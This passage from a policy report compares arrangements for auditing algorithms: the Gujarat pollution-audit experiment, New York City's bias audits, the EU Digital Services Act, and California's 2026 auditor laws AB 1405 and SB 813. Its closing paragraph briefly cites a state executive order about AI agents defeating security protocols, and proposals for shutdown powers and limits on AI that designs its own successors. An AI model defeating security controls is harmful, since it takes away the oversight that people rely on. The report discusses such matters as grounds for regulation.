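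A regulator that collected every audit could look for a suspicious number of impact ratios just above 0.80, much like the pollution readings just below the limit. New York City could not easily do this because it does not collect the audits centrally.

A company can mislead even an honest auditor by behaving differently during the audit. Plants in both of Gujarat's systems knew when the auditors would visit and could run their filters harder on those days. A software developer can similarly give the auditor a different model from the one it sells, and the auditor may not notice without a check such as a cryptographic commitment.

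The drop in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished violations. A law like New York's, which sets no minimum ratio, gives employers less reason to change a tool after an accurate but unfavourable audit. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### Other ways to organize an audit

Four existing or proposed arrangements differ from the Gujarat experiment in who appoints the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see and who checks the work:

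| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Visits to the plant | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings |
| Testing by a regulator | Regulator | Regulator | Black-box access | No outside checker specified |
| New York City's bias audits | Usually the firm | Usually the firm | Whatever the firm supplies | City agency, mainly after complaints |
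| EU audits of large platforms | Platform | Platform | All relevant data and premises | European Commission |
| California's registered auditors | Usually the firm | Usually the firm | Whatever the firm agrees to | State agency, after a report of misconduct |

In their Brookings paper, Kearns and Roth propose that regulators test companies' models themselves, as financial supervisors examine trading data. This would remove the commercial relationship between auditor and firm and allow continuous testing. They contrast this approach with the Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion fine against Facebook for breaking a 2011 privacy agreement. Newspapers, rather than the commission, uncovered the violations, and the new settlement contained almost no technical means of enforcement.

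Regulators may lack the powers or skills to test models themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* notes that many regulators have never had to inspect an algorithm, and discusses what legal powers they would need. New York's enforcement record shows that a regulator with few resources may find little. Testing by a regulator removes the client's influence over the auditor, but it exposes the audit to political influence because a regulator's priorities can change with the government, as the EEOC's did when it decided to close its pending disparate-impact charges.

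The EU's Digital Services Act keeps the private auditor but adds several safeguards. Its audit requirement applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 of the Act, as adopted in 2022, requires each of them to commission and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must not have provided other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, must agree not to provide them in the 12 months after it, and must not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

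The auditor has a right to all relevant data and premises and to answers to its questions, so a company cannot refuse solely because information is a trade secret. The audit ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is simply positive, the company has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. It must send the full report to the European Commission and publish a version that may omit confidential information. The Commission can also demand access to a company's algorithms and an explanation of them, so it can check an auditor's conclusions itself.

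Unlike a test of selection rates, these audits cover most of a platform's duties under the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce certain risks to society, such as discrimination. The Act sets no numerical fairness limit, so an auditor has to judge whether the company assessed the risk properly. Platforms must tell users the main parameters of the systems that recommend content, so the objective is not wholly secret. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, and the ten-year limit is much longer than the three-year limit that failed to keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

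Governments could also license private auditors and withdraw the licence of any who report falsely. Virginia's legislature has asked a state commission to recommend such a system for AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In Gujarat, the auditors who filed the false reports were already certified, which suggests that a licence is not enough by itself. Their reports became more accurate when someone other than the plants they audited appointed and paid them and checked their readings.

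### California's 2026 laws on AI auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors, Assembly Bill 1405 and Senate Bill 813. He said in a statement that AI "must be developed and deployed with meaningful safeguards to protect the public" (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to the enacted text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. Auditors must give the agency a description of their methods to publish, but they may leave out trade secrets. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the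 auditor from the register.

The law's main independence rules are these:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a system it helped to design.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the audited firm while working on its audit.
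- An auditor may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited firm with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Licensed accountants satisfy these rules by following their own profession's standards. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited firm for 12 months after the audit. The final law omits this ban, so an auditor can join the firm as soon as the audit ends.

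Under the rules, firms can still choose and pay their auditors, which is the main conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed. The law also does not provide for routine repeat audits. However, a regulator could assign auditors at random from a public register if the legislature ever required it.

According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must publish criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating some auditors as "independent verification organizations". These organisations must be able to assess the risks of AI systems and explain the measures they use. The firm they assess may pay them at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

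Audits under the law are voluntary, and the law takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. Firms may have a legal reason to take part. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant evidence, but the audit does not settle the case.

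### Whether the California laws cover fairness tests

Neither law mentions bias or fairness. Both define a covered audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that are necessary for compliance with state law. A review of an employer's procedures for preventing discrimination might qualify, since state law prohibits discrimination in hiring. A black-box test of a hiring tool's selection rates fits less well, because it examines what the tool does rather than how the firm controls it. An employer could also argue that such a test is not "necessary" for compliance, because California's employment regulations make anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim but do not require it.

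An earlier draft of SB 813 would plainly have covered a test of whether a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully. According to a California State Assembly analysis, its definition included any audit to verify whether an AI system complies with applicable state law. The final wording is narrower and less clear on this point, but it helps outside scrutiny because academics and journalists who test only a tool's outputs probably do not need to register.

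Neither law gives auditors a right to see a firm's model, data or training objective. AB 1405 does require the auditor's report to list any material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. If the developer of the hiring tool refused to name its target variable, and the audit covered that variable, the auditor would have to report the gap. But the report goes to the audited firm, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so job applicants might never learn about the gap. New York's law is stronger in this respect because it requires employers to publish a summary of the results.

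The Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade association, objected to duplication, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

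California may soon act faster, though mainly on dangers other than unfairness. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued later in September, refers to apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons and to AI agents defeating security protocols. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor ordered agencies to fast-track both auditor laws. In November a state report recommended mandatory independent safety testing during the training, development and deployment of AI models. The governor's summary of the report's proposals includes shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors, but not fairness audits of hiring tools.
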